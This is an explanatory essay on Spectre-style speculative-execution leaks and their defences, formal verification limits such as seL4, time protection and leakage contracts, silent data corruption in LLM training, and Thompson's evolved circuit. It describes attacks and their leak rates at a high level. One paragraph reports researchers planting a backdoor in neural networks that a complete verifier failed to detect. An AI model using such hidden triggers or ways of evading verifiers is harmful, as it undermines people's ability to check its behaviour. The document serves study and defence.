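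McIlroy and colleagues trace the problem to optimisation. A cache is useful because programs run faster when it already holds what they need. Running time therefore depends on the cache's hidden state, and anyone who can measure it can learn something about that state. McIlroy and colleagues consider two ways to keep the speed while hiding the timing differences. An optimisation could switch itself off after a fixed number of uses, before the differences add up, but it would then save at most a fixed amount of time, perhaps a second, which is negligible for a program that runs for days. Alternatively, the processor could later delay the program by the amount of time it had saved, but the program would then be no faster overall. They conclude that the only way to avoid timing leaks may be to give up such optimisations and make running time independent of hidden state.

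The argument about repetition is more rigorous than the claim that it applies to nearly every optimisation, which McIlroy and colleagues support only informally. The model is also deterministic, while real measurements contain noise that slows an attacker down. More importantly, the argument concerns whether a program can observe hidden state, which may not contain anyone else's secrets. A program with its own cache could learn only about its own past. McIlroy and colleagues accept that the danger arises when different parties share a resource. Designers can therefore keep a cache and divide it among its users, although each then gets less of it.

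### Why Chrome separated sites

Chrome's developers eventually chose to put different websites in separate processes, or running programs, because the operating system and the processor keep each process's memory separate. A browser can instead run code from several sites in one process and rely on the JavaScript engine to check that no site reads another's data, but speculative execution can bypass those checks. McIlroy and colleagues found that, on most processors of the time, code in most languages that offer a clock could read all the memory of its own process. A page from one site could therefore read another site's data if both were in the same process.

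The V8 team first tried to protect the engine by changing its code. They used Octane, a standard set of JavaScript tests, to measure how much several fixes slowed the engine.

| Repair in V8 | Running time on Octane, compared with no repair |
|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch | 2.8 times as long |
| Keep calculated jumps away from the usual predictor | 1.52 times as long |
| Make every read after a wrong guess harmless | 19% longer |
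| Make only out-of-range list lookups harmless | 10% longer |

The repairs that slow programs less let the processor keep speculating but add arithmetic that changes the address if a prediction is wrong, so the processor reads a harmless location instead of a secret. They are faster because each covers fewer kinds of misprediction. When the JavaScript engine stopped speculation at every branch, some Octane tests took five times as long. The measurements cover only that engine, on tests that exercise it heavily, so they don't show how much slower a whole computer became.

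How much an operating system's repair slows a program depends on what the program does. Removing the kernel's memory from a program's address map adds work each time the program calls the kernel. A program that mostly does arithmetic hardly slows down, while one that sends many small network messages may slow down noticeably. Better designs can reduce the slowdown. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, in *REGISTER HIDING & SHADOWCFI*, hide the contents of registers when the processor predicts wrongly, so that the work it later abandons can't use secrets held there. They report that a Linux kernel with this protection runs faster on AMD's Zen 4 processors than one with the default repair.

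The V8 team also couldn't be sure what some repairs did. To stop speculation on Intel processors, they used an instruction that Intel recommended but had originally designed to control the order of memory reads. The instruction's workings are proprietary, so people outside Intel could not check whether it stopped every kind of speculative work or only some.

Other Spectre defences add arithmetic that never changes a result when a program runs as the ISA describes, so an optimising compiler can treat it as wasted effort and remove it. While the team was working on these defences, one of its engineers added an optimisation to V8 that accidentally removed some of them. Compilers can delete the correction in Kahan summation for much the same reason. Losing a Spectre defence is harder to notice because the program still gives the same answers, whereas losing Kahan's correction can change a total.

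The team could not fully defend against one form of speculation. To save time, a processor may predict that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write that is still waiting, and so use the old value from memory. Software defences therefore can't assume that a program will read back the value it has just stored. The team could deal with part of the problem by clearing unused memory, which slowed programs by 1% to 4%. A fuller defence would have meant redesigning part of the compiler, perhaps over several years, without any guarantee of success. The team would also have had to protect the millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser.

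Chrome's developers therefore stopped relying on the JavaScript engine to keep sites apart and put different sites in different processes, an arrangement called site isolation. A malicious page may still be able to read everything in its own process, but other sites' data should no longer be there. The attacks that McIlroy and colleagues had built all worked within a single process. Kocher and colleagues had also extracted data across process boundaries, so site isolation doesn't stop every Spectre attack. Browsers still depend on fixes in the operating system and the processor to stop attacks between processes.

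### How researchers found the flaws

The designs had been in use for more than twenty years, since at least Intel's Pentium Pro, which was released in 1995 and executed instructions speculatively. Timing leaks, the other half of the problem, were also publicly known. In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a calculation takes can reveal a secret key, and in 2005 Daniel Bernstein used cache timing to attack AES, a widely used cipher. McIlroy and colleagues remark that some of the best people in the field overlooked the flaws for decades.

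Several groups then found Spectre and Meltdown at about the same time. Jann Horn of Project Zero, a security team at Google, reported both to processor makers in 2017. Kocher was working on Spectre independently, and the resulting paper has ten authors from universities in Austria, Australia and the United States and from two companies, Cyberus Technology and Rambus. They reported their work before learning that it overlapped with Project Zero's. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and at Cyberus also discovered Meltdown independently.

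Kocher and colleagues found the flaws without knowing the processors' complete design. They understood in general how caches, out-of-order execution and branch prediction work, and they could measure the cache precisely with methods from earlier attacks. Processor makers keep the details of their predictors confidential, but other researchers had already inferred some of them for Intel chips through experiments, and Kocher and colleagues ran more.

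Knowing the complete design was not enough by itself to find Spectre. Processor designers knew far more about speculation than any outsider, but to make a processor correct they only had to ensure that abandoned work left the visible state unchanged. The people who found Spectre asked what that work left in the hidden state and who could measure it. Someone who knew only the ISA could not have got that far, because the ISA does not describe abandoned work. The near-simultaneous discoveries suggest that people with the right partial knowledge could by then reach the question fairly easily, although the groups also drew on much of the same earlier research.

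### New attacks up to 2026

Kocher and colleagues warned in 2018 that fixes for particular processors would be makeshift. They argued that a sound solution required new processor designs and an ISA that specifies which hidden information a processor may reveal. Researchers have since developed this last idea into leakage contracts. Meanwhile, new attacks have kept appearing. Trujillo and colleagues list several later forms of Spectre v2, including two from 2022 and two from 2023. *Branch Privilege Injection*, published in 2025, describes another that got past the hardware defences in six generations of Intel processors.

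Three more sets of results followed in August and September 2026. *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) reports that researchers at MIT found a gap in defences on Intel and AMD processors. Intel replied in *TONTOU* (2026) that its existing guidance covers the behaviour, while AMD is fixing the problem, according to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026). Commercial chips from SiFive and T-Head that use RISC-V, an open ISA, proved vulnerable to all the major forms of Spectre, and Linux has accepted some patches, according to *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (SC Media, 2026). *Branch Target Reuse* (VUSec, 2026) reports attacks that affect just-in-time compilers in browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel. Hardware vendors replied that software should use protections their chips already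 provide, and Linux and Oracle have deployed defences.

The RISC-V result supports the argument that Spectre comes from optimisation and not from one company's mistake. RISC-V has a different history from x86, but its faster chips also speculate, and they leak in the same ways.

### How serious the leaks are

An attacker normally has to get code running on the victim's machine. On a personal computer, this removes much of the danger, because an installed malicious program can usually read the user's files directly, without Spectre. The risk is greater where people routinely run code they don't trust. Cloud companies run programs for competing customers on the same hardware, and browsers run code from nearly every page they open. Site isolation helps, but as of September 2026 Firefox had not fully deployed it, according to VUSec. The group found its attack feasible in Firefox's JavaScript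 engine, though turning the test into a complete attack on the browser would take more work.

These attacks also only read data. Abandoned work can't change the visible state, so Spectre by itself doesn't let anyone alter a file or take over a program, though an attacker might use a stolen password to do so.

Most demonstrated attacks leak data slowly. The table shows how long each attack would take, at its published rate, to copy a 32-byte cryptographic key or 16 gigabytes of memory, assuming that the attack is already running and every bit arrives correctly.

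| Demonstration | Rate | 32-byte key | 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Branch Privilege Injection*, Intel | 5.6 KiB per second | 0.006 seconds | 32 days |
| McIlroy and colleagues, C++ | over 1,000 bytes per second | about 0.03 seconds | about 6 months |
| RISC-V, Xuantie C910 | 338 bytes per second | 0.1 seconds | 18 months |
| McIlroy and colleagues, JavaScript with a coarse clock | over 10 bytes per second | about 3 seconds | about 50 years |
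| VUSec, Linux on Intel | 8 bytes per second | 4 seconds | 63 years |
| MIT, Linux on AMD | about 5 bytes per second | 6 seconds | 100 years |
| Cloudflare Workers | 2 bits per minute | 2 hours | over 100,000 years |

Low leak rates therefore protect a large database much better than they protect a password. They give little protection to a short secret that an attacker can locate. In the MIT test on an AMD machine, the researchers needed about nine minutes to find where the operating system was in memory, and they succeeded in all ten attempts. Gordon reports that they then copied the file containing the administrator's scrambled password in half of their attempts. An attacker who can stay on the machine can try again. Some other attacks are much less reliable. McIlroy and colleagues built one that could in principle leak 2,500 bytes per second, but at first it worked only 0.01% of the time,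 and they could raise this to no more than 20%.

There is little evidence of criminals using these methods. In August 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had found no signs of active exploitation on Workers in the previous three years. Intel also told the MIT researchers that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack of this kind on its processors. Criminals usually have easier options, such as stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs, which don't require detailed knowledge of a particular chip.

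This evidence is weaker than it would be for an ordinary break-in. Someone who steals a file through a software bug often leaves an entry in a log, because the program has done something visible. A speculative read leaves no such entry, because it doesn't change the state that the ISA defines. Defenders have to look for indirect signs, such as unusual numbers of wrong predictions or cache misses, and they can overlook a slow attack. Cloudflare's report also covers a service that already had defences, so it provides little information about unpatched machines.

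## What formal proofs cover and how interfaces can be extended

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip meets its specification, usually with software that checks every step. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and whoever writes the model decides what to leave out. The ISA, for example, leaves out running time, which Spectre exploits.

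### What the seL4 proofs leave out

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel for machines where security and safety are critical. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe its verification as a chain of six models. The top one states the security goals, for instance that one program cannot learn another's secrets. Below it come a model of access rights, a description of every request that programs can make to the kernel, a version of that description that a computer can run, the kernel's C code and finally its machine code. For each pair of neighbouring models, researchers proved that the lower one does nothing that the upper one rules out. The proofs now run to well over a million lines.

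The chain ends at the ISA, which defines what the machine code means. According to *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018), the proofs show that no part of the machine's state that the kernel accesses can carry a secret from one program to another. They don't cover state unknown to the kernel, such as a branch predictor's records. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) adds that the verification does not model time and so supports no claims about timing leaks. This is a stated limit, not an error in the proofs, but a customer who knows only that seL4 is "verified" could easily expect more.

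### Certified neural networks and rounding

A model can also be wrong about something it includes. Verifiers for neural networks try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. For example, a verifier might certify that a network will still classify an image of a handwritten 7 as a 7 as long as no pixel changes by more than 1%. A "complete" verifier can in principle settle every such question, but many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, even though the real network rounds its results.

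Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched among altered images that a complete verifier had certified as safe for trained image classifiers. They found some that the running network misclassified. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose real robustness differed radically from the verifier's result. They could also add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's answers, without the verifier detecting it. Making tiny changes to the network's weights defeated this construction, but they expected that others were possible.

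Some verifiers do allow for rounding in their own calculations, so the range they report always contains the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the deployed network may not produce the exact answer. For (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, interval arithmetic correctly gives a range from 1 to 1. A machine that computes the sum as (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gets 0, which is outside that range. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to be sensitive to the order and precision of the arithmetic, and all of the verifiers gave wrong results.

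These researchers searched for failures or built networks to produce them, so their results don't show how often an ordinary certificate is wrong. A verifier can avoid the problem by certifying an answer only if its margin over the alternatives exceeds the largest possible rounding error. But calculating that error requires knowing how the deployed machine orders and rounds its operations, and on a busy server those details can change from one request to the next.

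### How a correct implementation can lose a secret

An implementation can follow a secure specification exactly and still reveal secrets, so adding the missing details to a model is not enough to protect them. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator whose specification allows it to return any integer, so an implementation that returns the value of a secret variable meets the specification.

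Suppose the generator returns a digit from 0 to 9, and the secret is one digit of a PIN. Under the specification, someone who receives a 7 learns nothing about the PIN digit, because any result can occur with any PIN digit. Suppose the implementation always returns the PIN digit itself. Every result is still a digit from 0 to 9, so a tester who checks one run at a time will never find an error. The leak appears only when the tester compares runs with different PIN digits and sees that the result changes from 3 to 7 when the PIN digit does.

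*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) explains the general problem. Most requirements apply to single runs. A specification meets such a requirement when every run it allows is acceptable. A correct implementation produces only runs that the specification allows, so it meets the requirement too. Secrecy, however, is a condition on the whole set of runs. For each run and each other possible secret, the set must also contain a run with that other secret that looks the same to an observer. An implementation usually produces only some of the runs its specification allows, and it may leave out the matching run. In the PIN example, the specification allows 100 combinations of secret and result, but the implementation produces only 10, each with a different result.

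Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, and it applies to processors. An ISA lets an instruction take any number of cycles, so a processor can comply with it even if that number depends on a secret. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives a similar example involving interrupts, the signals devices send to request a response from the processor. An ISA often lets the processor finish a few more instructions before it responds. A chip that responded immediately only when a secret bit was 1 would follow the ISA in every run but still reveal the bit. *InSpectre* (Guanciale, Balliu and Dam, 2019) concludes that correctness and side channels are largely separate matters, because proofs of correctness concern a program's inputs and outputs and miss these differences between runs.

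The seL4 researchers avoided the paradox with a specification that allows only one observable behaviour in each situation, so a secret cannot affect which behaviour occurs. Buckley and colleagues say that this cannot work for timing, because processor makers don't specify the order of memory accesses or how the cache chooses what to discard, and a model with all those details would be far too complex for a proof.

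### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems provide "time protection", just as they already stop programs from reading each other's memory. The kernel would prevent programs with different owners from sharing hidden state, either by dividing a resource between the owners or by resetting it whenever the processor switches from one owner to another.

The kernel can divide a large cache because it chooses where in memory to put each program's data. It hands out memory in pages, typically of 4 KB, and a page's address determines which groups of places in the cache its lines can use. Pages that use the same groups have the same "colour". For a cache of size S with w places in each group and pages of size P, the number of colours is

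S / (w × P).

A cache of 8 MB with 16 places per group has 128 colours, so the kernel could give 64 to each of two owners so that neither could displace the other's data. A 32 KB cache with eight places per group has only one colour, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to empty it at every switch.

Emptying the cache creates another leak. The processor must first copy any changed lines back to memory, so the next program could time the delay to learn how much its predecessor had written. The kernel therefore always waits as long as the slowest case would take. It also keeps a separate copy of its own code and most of its data for each owner, because a program can detect which parts of a shared kernel another program has recently used. The copies must still share a few pieces of data, and the kernel has to access these predictably enough to reveal nothing. It also has to control when devices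 may interrupt, since an interrupt set up by one program could arrive while another is running.

Ge and colleagues built this into an experimental version of seL4. According to Buckley and colleagues, it slowed programs only a little and removed most of the leaks, but no available instruction on mainstream x86 and Arm processors could reset some of the state in branch predictors and in the units that fetch data in advance. Other researchers later added an instruction to reset such state, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. It increased the size of the circuit by 0.4%, took no longer than emptying the data cache, and removed every known timing leak between programs on that processor.

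With suitable hardware available, Buckley and colleagues proved that a system has time protection if every owner's accesses stay inside its own share of memory and the hardware meets a list of requirements. They could not know the exact sequence of memory accesses, so they proved the result for every possible sequence within the set of addresses a program might touch. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of those sequences an implementation uses. In 2023 they were still working on fitting this result into the existing seL4 proofs. The proof covers a single core whose owners never communicate, and excludes interference through the memory controller.

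### Leakage contracts

Time protection isolates programs from each other, but it doesn't help a program whose own running time depends on its secrets. In *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, Reineke (2026) gives the example of a program that waits for either 1 second or 100 seconds, depending on a secret. This program leaks on any processor, so hardware designers alone cannot prevent side channels. In another of the paper's examples, a program multiplies its input by a secret. It may leak on one processor and not on another, because some processors multiply by zero faster. A programmer can't tell from the ISA which kind of processor will run the program.

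A leakage contract extends the ISA by listing what each instruction may reveal through side channels. Reineke's main example is a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. An attacker can see in which cycle each instruction finishes. Suppose the contract lists only the dividend, the number being divided. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 then look identical under the contract, but the first takes 1 cycle and the second takes 32. The contract misses this leak, so it has to list the divisor.

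To make this exact, let s be the visible state at the start of a run, including the program and its data, and let m be the processor's hidden state. Let C(s) be the contract trace, which is the sequence of everything the contract lists as the program runs. Let A(s, m) be what the attacker observes. The contract is sound for the processor if, for all s, s′ and m,

C(s) = C(s′) implies A(s, m) = A(s′, m).

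A program is secure under the contract if C(s) = C(s′) whenever s and s′ both contain that program and differ only in their secrets. If the contract is sound and the program is secure under it, then A(s, m) = A(s′, m), so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. Both runs start from the same hidden state, so this result doesn't cover secrets that earlier programs left in the cache, a problem that time protection addresses.

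A sound contract can list more than an attacker can learn. Dividing by 7 takes as long as dividing by 8, so an attacker can't tell the two divisors apart, but a contract that lists the whole divisor distinguishes them. A contract that lists only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 is more precise. The table applies three contracts to a program that divides a public number by a secret one.

| What division may reveal | Sound for this processor? | Secret divisor from 0 to 9 | Secret divisor from 2 to 9 |
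|---|---|---|---|
| The dividend | No | Secure under the contract, but leaks | Secure |
| The divisor | Yes | Not secure | Not secure under the contract, but doesn't leak |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | Not secure | Secure |

The contract serves the same purpose as a logic gate's delay file. The processor's designers prove once that the contract is sound, and programmers then check their programs against it without knowing about caches or pipelines.

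Cryptographers have long followed rules that amount to an unwritten contract. They avoid branching on a secret, using a secret as a memory address, or passing a secret to an instruction whose running time depends on its inputs. Modern processors break this contract when they speculate, so researchers have written contracts that also cover the instructions a processor may run after a wrong guess.

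### Results so far

Researchers have proved contracts sound only for fairly simple processors. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaSyn, a tool that writes the contract automatically. The user supplies a list of possible leaks, such as the value of a divisor or whether the program takes a branch. LeaSyn simulates many pairs of short runs and records which pairs differ in timing. It chooses the contract that accounts for all of those differences while distinguishing as few of the other pairs as possible. It then searches for a leak that the contract misses and, if it finds one, chooses a new contract. When it finds no more, it tries to prove that the contract is sound.

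This worked for all six processors tested, which handle instructions in two or three stages, and took between about 3 and 45 hours for each. The contracts for the three versions of Ibex, a production-quality design, include a real case of Reineke's example, in which division by zero takes a different time from other divisions. For five of the six processors, more than 99% of the pairs that the contract separated actually differed in timing. For the sixth, a version of Ibex with a very small cache, the figure was 58%. That cache reveals only whether a program reads the same address twice in a row, but the menu had no item for this, so LeaSyn had to list whole addresses.

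Wang and colleagues also tried an earlier method that relies only on tests. Even with about two million tests, it produced a contract for the basic version of Ibex that missed at least one leak. LeaSyn's own contracts don't cover leaks from speculative execution.

Testing can handle larger designs. In *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025) simulated two open-source RISC-V processors and looked for programs that broke a contract, which can reveal a problem before the chip is manufactured. They left out multiplication and division, which would have produced violations almost immediately. In Rocket, which executes instructions in order through five stages, they found no violations in runs of up to a million tests. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the contract is sound. BOOM has ten stages and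 executes instructions speculatively and out of order, as fast commercial chips do. With the best of four ways of choosing tests, half of 100 runs found a violation in BOOM within 279 tests.

Granite, the method that Lau and colleagues published in July 2026, provides the most complete proof. Their processor has four stages, predicts branches and handles interrupts, but runs only a selection of RISC-V instructions. To avoid the refinement paradox, they require that every choice affecting timing depend only on public information, which includes anything the contract lists. In symbols, there must be a function g such that

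timing = g(public information).

Designers can choose any timing behavior that depends only on information listed in the contract, so the specification doesn't fix how long an instruction takes or exactly when the processor responds to an interrupt. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, as long as the contract lists whether an input is zero. The proof rules out undiscovered timing leaks as well as known ones because it doesn't rely on a list of attacks.

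The work also exposed a mistake in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address the program has stored in a particular register. That address affects which instructions run next, and therefore the timing, but the first version of the contract did not list it. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until they added it. Earlier researchers who verified RISC-V software had missed the same leak, because the ISA alone gives no reason to consider it.

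Lau and colleagues then combined their proof with an automatic check of the machine code for the Salsa20 cipher. This produced a single theorem that the key and the message cannot affect the timing of the processor's external signals when it runs that code. The contract is not part of the theorem's statement, so an error in the contract could not make the theorem false. The theorem still assumes a model of memory in which response times vary with addresses but not with the stored data. Users must also trust the proof checker and an unverified program of about 200 lines that translates the design into a standard hardware language. The researchers have not yet tested the design on a physical chip.

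### Closed designs and false assumptions

Most computers use processors whose designs are secret, so outside researchers cannot prove anything about them. They can only test finished chips, and have found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. Reineke thinks the manufacturers probably couldn't use current proof methods either, because their designs are too complex. One method does scale to BOOM, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secrets. It excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data, and few useful programs can do without them.

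Intel, Arm and the RISC-V developers have taken a step towards contracts by listing instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process. On Intel and Arm processors, software has to switch this guarantee on. Reineke notes that the guarantee doesn't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and researchers have not yet worked out how to express it precisely as a leakage contract. x86 also has no official formal specification to attach a contract to. Intel and AMD specify it in prose and informal code, whereas Arm has released a version of its own specification that a computer can run.

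Proofs about software can also rest on false assumptions. According to Lau and colleagues, HACL\*, a verified library of cryptographic code, assumes that multiplying integers always takes the same time, which is untrue on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors. OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption, shipped code that was secure only under a model that ignored such differences. A proof's guarantee can therefore fail on a real machine even if the mathematics is correct. A timing contract also doesn't cover power consumption, which needs a separate contract, such as the one researchers have verified for the Ibex processor.

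Contracts also limit what hardware designers can change later. Suppose the next version of Reineke's processor also divides by 2 in a single cycle. A contract that lists the whole divisor is still sound, so every program secure under it remains secure. The more precise contract, which lists only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, is no longer sound, and a program with a secret divisor from 2 to 9 starts to leak information about it. A less precise contract leaves designers more freedom, but programmers have to avoid operations that are harmless on the current chip.

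## Hardware that does not behave as digital logic

A formal proof about a processor covers its design, not the individual chip in a server. Spectre leaks secrets from chips that meet their specification, but some chips miscalculate, often without any sign of an error. This breaks the guarantee programmers rely on most, which is that results are correct.

### Voltages and margins

Digital circuits represent ones and zeros as ranges of voltage. In a typical 5-volt circuit, a gate outputs at least 4.4 volts for a 1, and the next gate treats anything above 3.5 volts as a 1. Interference can therefore lower the voltage by up to 0.9 volts without changing the bit. Each gate outputs a full-strength voltage, so small disturbances don't build up from one gate to the next.

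Engineers leave a margin of time as well. At 3 billion cycles per second, a cycle lasts 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Suppose the slowest signal in an adding circuit takes 300 picoseconds, which leaves a margin of 33. If ageing slows the circuit's transistors by 12%, that signal takes 336 picoseconds, and the processor stores the result before the last digit changes. The stored digit is wrong, but it is still an ordinary 0 or 1, so later gates process it as usual. Most sums still come out right because their signals finish sooner. Adding 1 to the binary number 0111 sends a carry through every digit, which takes the longest, while adding 1 to 0100 changes only one digit.

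Main memory stores bits as electric charges, and heavy use of some cells can disturb neighbouring cells. Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that this disturbance changed bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A 2024 update to the DDR5 memory standard lets chips count how often programs use each row of cells. However, *When Mitigations Backfire*, a 2025 paper cited in *Loaded Dice* (2026), describes timing leaks in defences that rely on these counts.

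### Processors that pass their tests

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size, and it skipped the file if the size was 0. One machine sometimes got 0 for files that were not empty. Its logs showed no errors, and the fault seemed random because the software spread its work over many processor cores. When the engineers used one core at a time, they found that core 59 got certain powers of 1.1 wrong every time.

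| Calculation, keeping only the whole number | Correct answer | Defective processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |

This processor would have passed a test that happened to use 1.1⁵². To isolate the faulty instruction, the engineers had to cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down to 60.

Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a similar rate at Google, with a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. They warned that a small change to a program can greatly affect its reliability, because the defect may affect only one component of the processor.

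*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a later estimate for Google of about 1,000 defective chips per million, based on 11 computing platforms. Newer chips get more factory testing, but the problem has not materially improved. The true number is probably higher, since Google can count a defective chip only after a test exposes it.

### Errors during the training of language models

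The owner of one laptop will probably never encounter such a chip, but at Google's rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten. Companies train large language models on clusters of this size for weeks or months. At each step, the chips calculate a gradient, which determines how to adjust the model's weights, and combine their results, so an error on one chip can spread to the whole model. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

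*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, pairing each with a healthy machine and training identical models on both. The software kept the order of operations the same, so healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from faulty hardware.

In one experiment, the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, which stopped errors from accumulating. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. In another experiment, they let the errors accumulate, and the weights drifted apart, but the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, remained nearly identical. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, after which its weights quickly drifted.

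They also took an existing model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on six sets of questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading test, and the finished model scored 0% on that test instead of 90.8%. Each faulty machine trained its models alone, which makes the effects of the faults easier to see than in a large cluster of mostly healthy machines.

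Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, measured how often corruption occurs in practice. Their detection system, Aegis, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. That is about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate. Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

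### Why the errors are hard to notice

A wrong result from faulty hardware is usually an ordinary number. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the gates of a data-centre GPU running 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced infinity or NaN, which training software can easily check for.

Training also tolerates small errors. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, and at first the loss changed by less than 5%. Harmless changes can have larger effects than a real fault. Running the same training on 128 GPUs instead of 64 shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did, because the software divided up the work differently.

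Zheng and colleagues also examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard monitoring of error counters, clock speeds and temperature limits showed nothing unusual. In the company's experience, synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, because an error may occur only during a particular operation on a particular range of numbers. About 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after installation, so testing new hardware is not enough.

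Even a crash can mislead engineers about where a fault is. In one case, a GPU made an error while preparing data, and correct code later crashed because two sizes did not match. Engineers usually suspect the software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Collecting more data can also make the fault harder to find. Two of the GPUs made fewer errors when the researchers recorded their intermediate results, probably because the recording changed the timing.

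### Repeating and checking calculations

The most reliable check is to repeat a calculation on another chip and compare every bit. Repeating it on the same chip would miss a defect like core 59's, which gave the same wrong answer each time. The comparison works only if healthy chips always agree, so the software has to fix the order of additions. At ByteDance, fixing the order changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, far less than the slowdowns reported for deterministic language-model servers.

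SDCHunter, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, repeats work only when something looks wrong, because repeating all of it would double the computation. It divides the cluster into two groups, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of their results. After finding the part of the cluster where the results diverge, it replays the suspicious step in more detail to identify the faulty GPU. ByteDance has used it to deal with 40 incidents.

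A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a GPU multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] by B = [5 6; 7 8] and gets AB = [19 22; 43 50],

where semicolons separate the rows. The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the column (11, 15) also gives 41 and 93. If a fault had turned the 50 into 58, the second row of AB would have added up to 101, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the check needs only about 0.05% as many arithmetic operations as the multiplication.

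Rounding complicates this method because the two totals can differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues found that checksums could not reliably separate faults from rounding, and recommended recomputation. Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by taking the totals inside the GPU's matrix units, where numbers are still in 32-bit format. With totals taken from 16-bit results, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to catch it as reliably. When a total looks suspicious, Aegis saves a small part of the calculation and repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

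To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. Aegis also compares the original and recomputed results, which exposed 12 of the 18 incidents. One was a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that the built-in error correction had missed.

Aegis slowed training by 0.86%, partly because it applied checksums to only a sample of the multiplications. The researchers know of one faulty GPU that it missed, where the error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis didn't cover. When a check finds an error, the software may have to redo little of the training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating the latest step effectively limited the damage.

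### Thompson's evolved circuit

In all these cases, a departure from digital logic was a fault, but in 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that needed such departures to work. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he made it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose gates and connections a computer can rearrange. He used a 10-by-10 grid of cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell could combine signals from its neighbours, and a string of 1,800 bits set every cell's function and connections.

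The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passed through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of even the faster tone lasted about 20,000 times as long.

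Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to produce the design. It began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the output. The score depended on the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering existing strings, and high-scoring strings were more likely to be chosen as parents.

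None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it appeared to separate the tones perfectly, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

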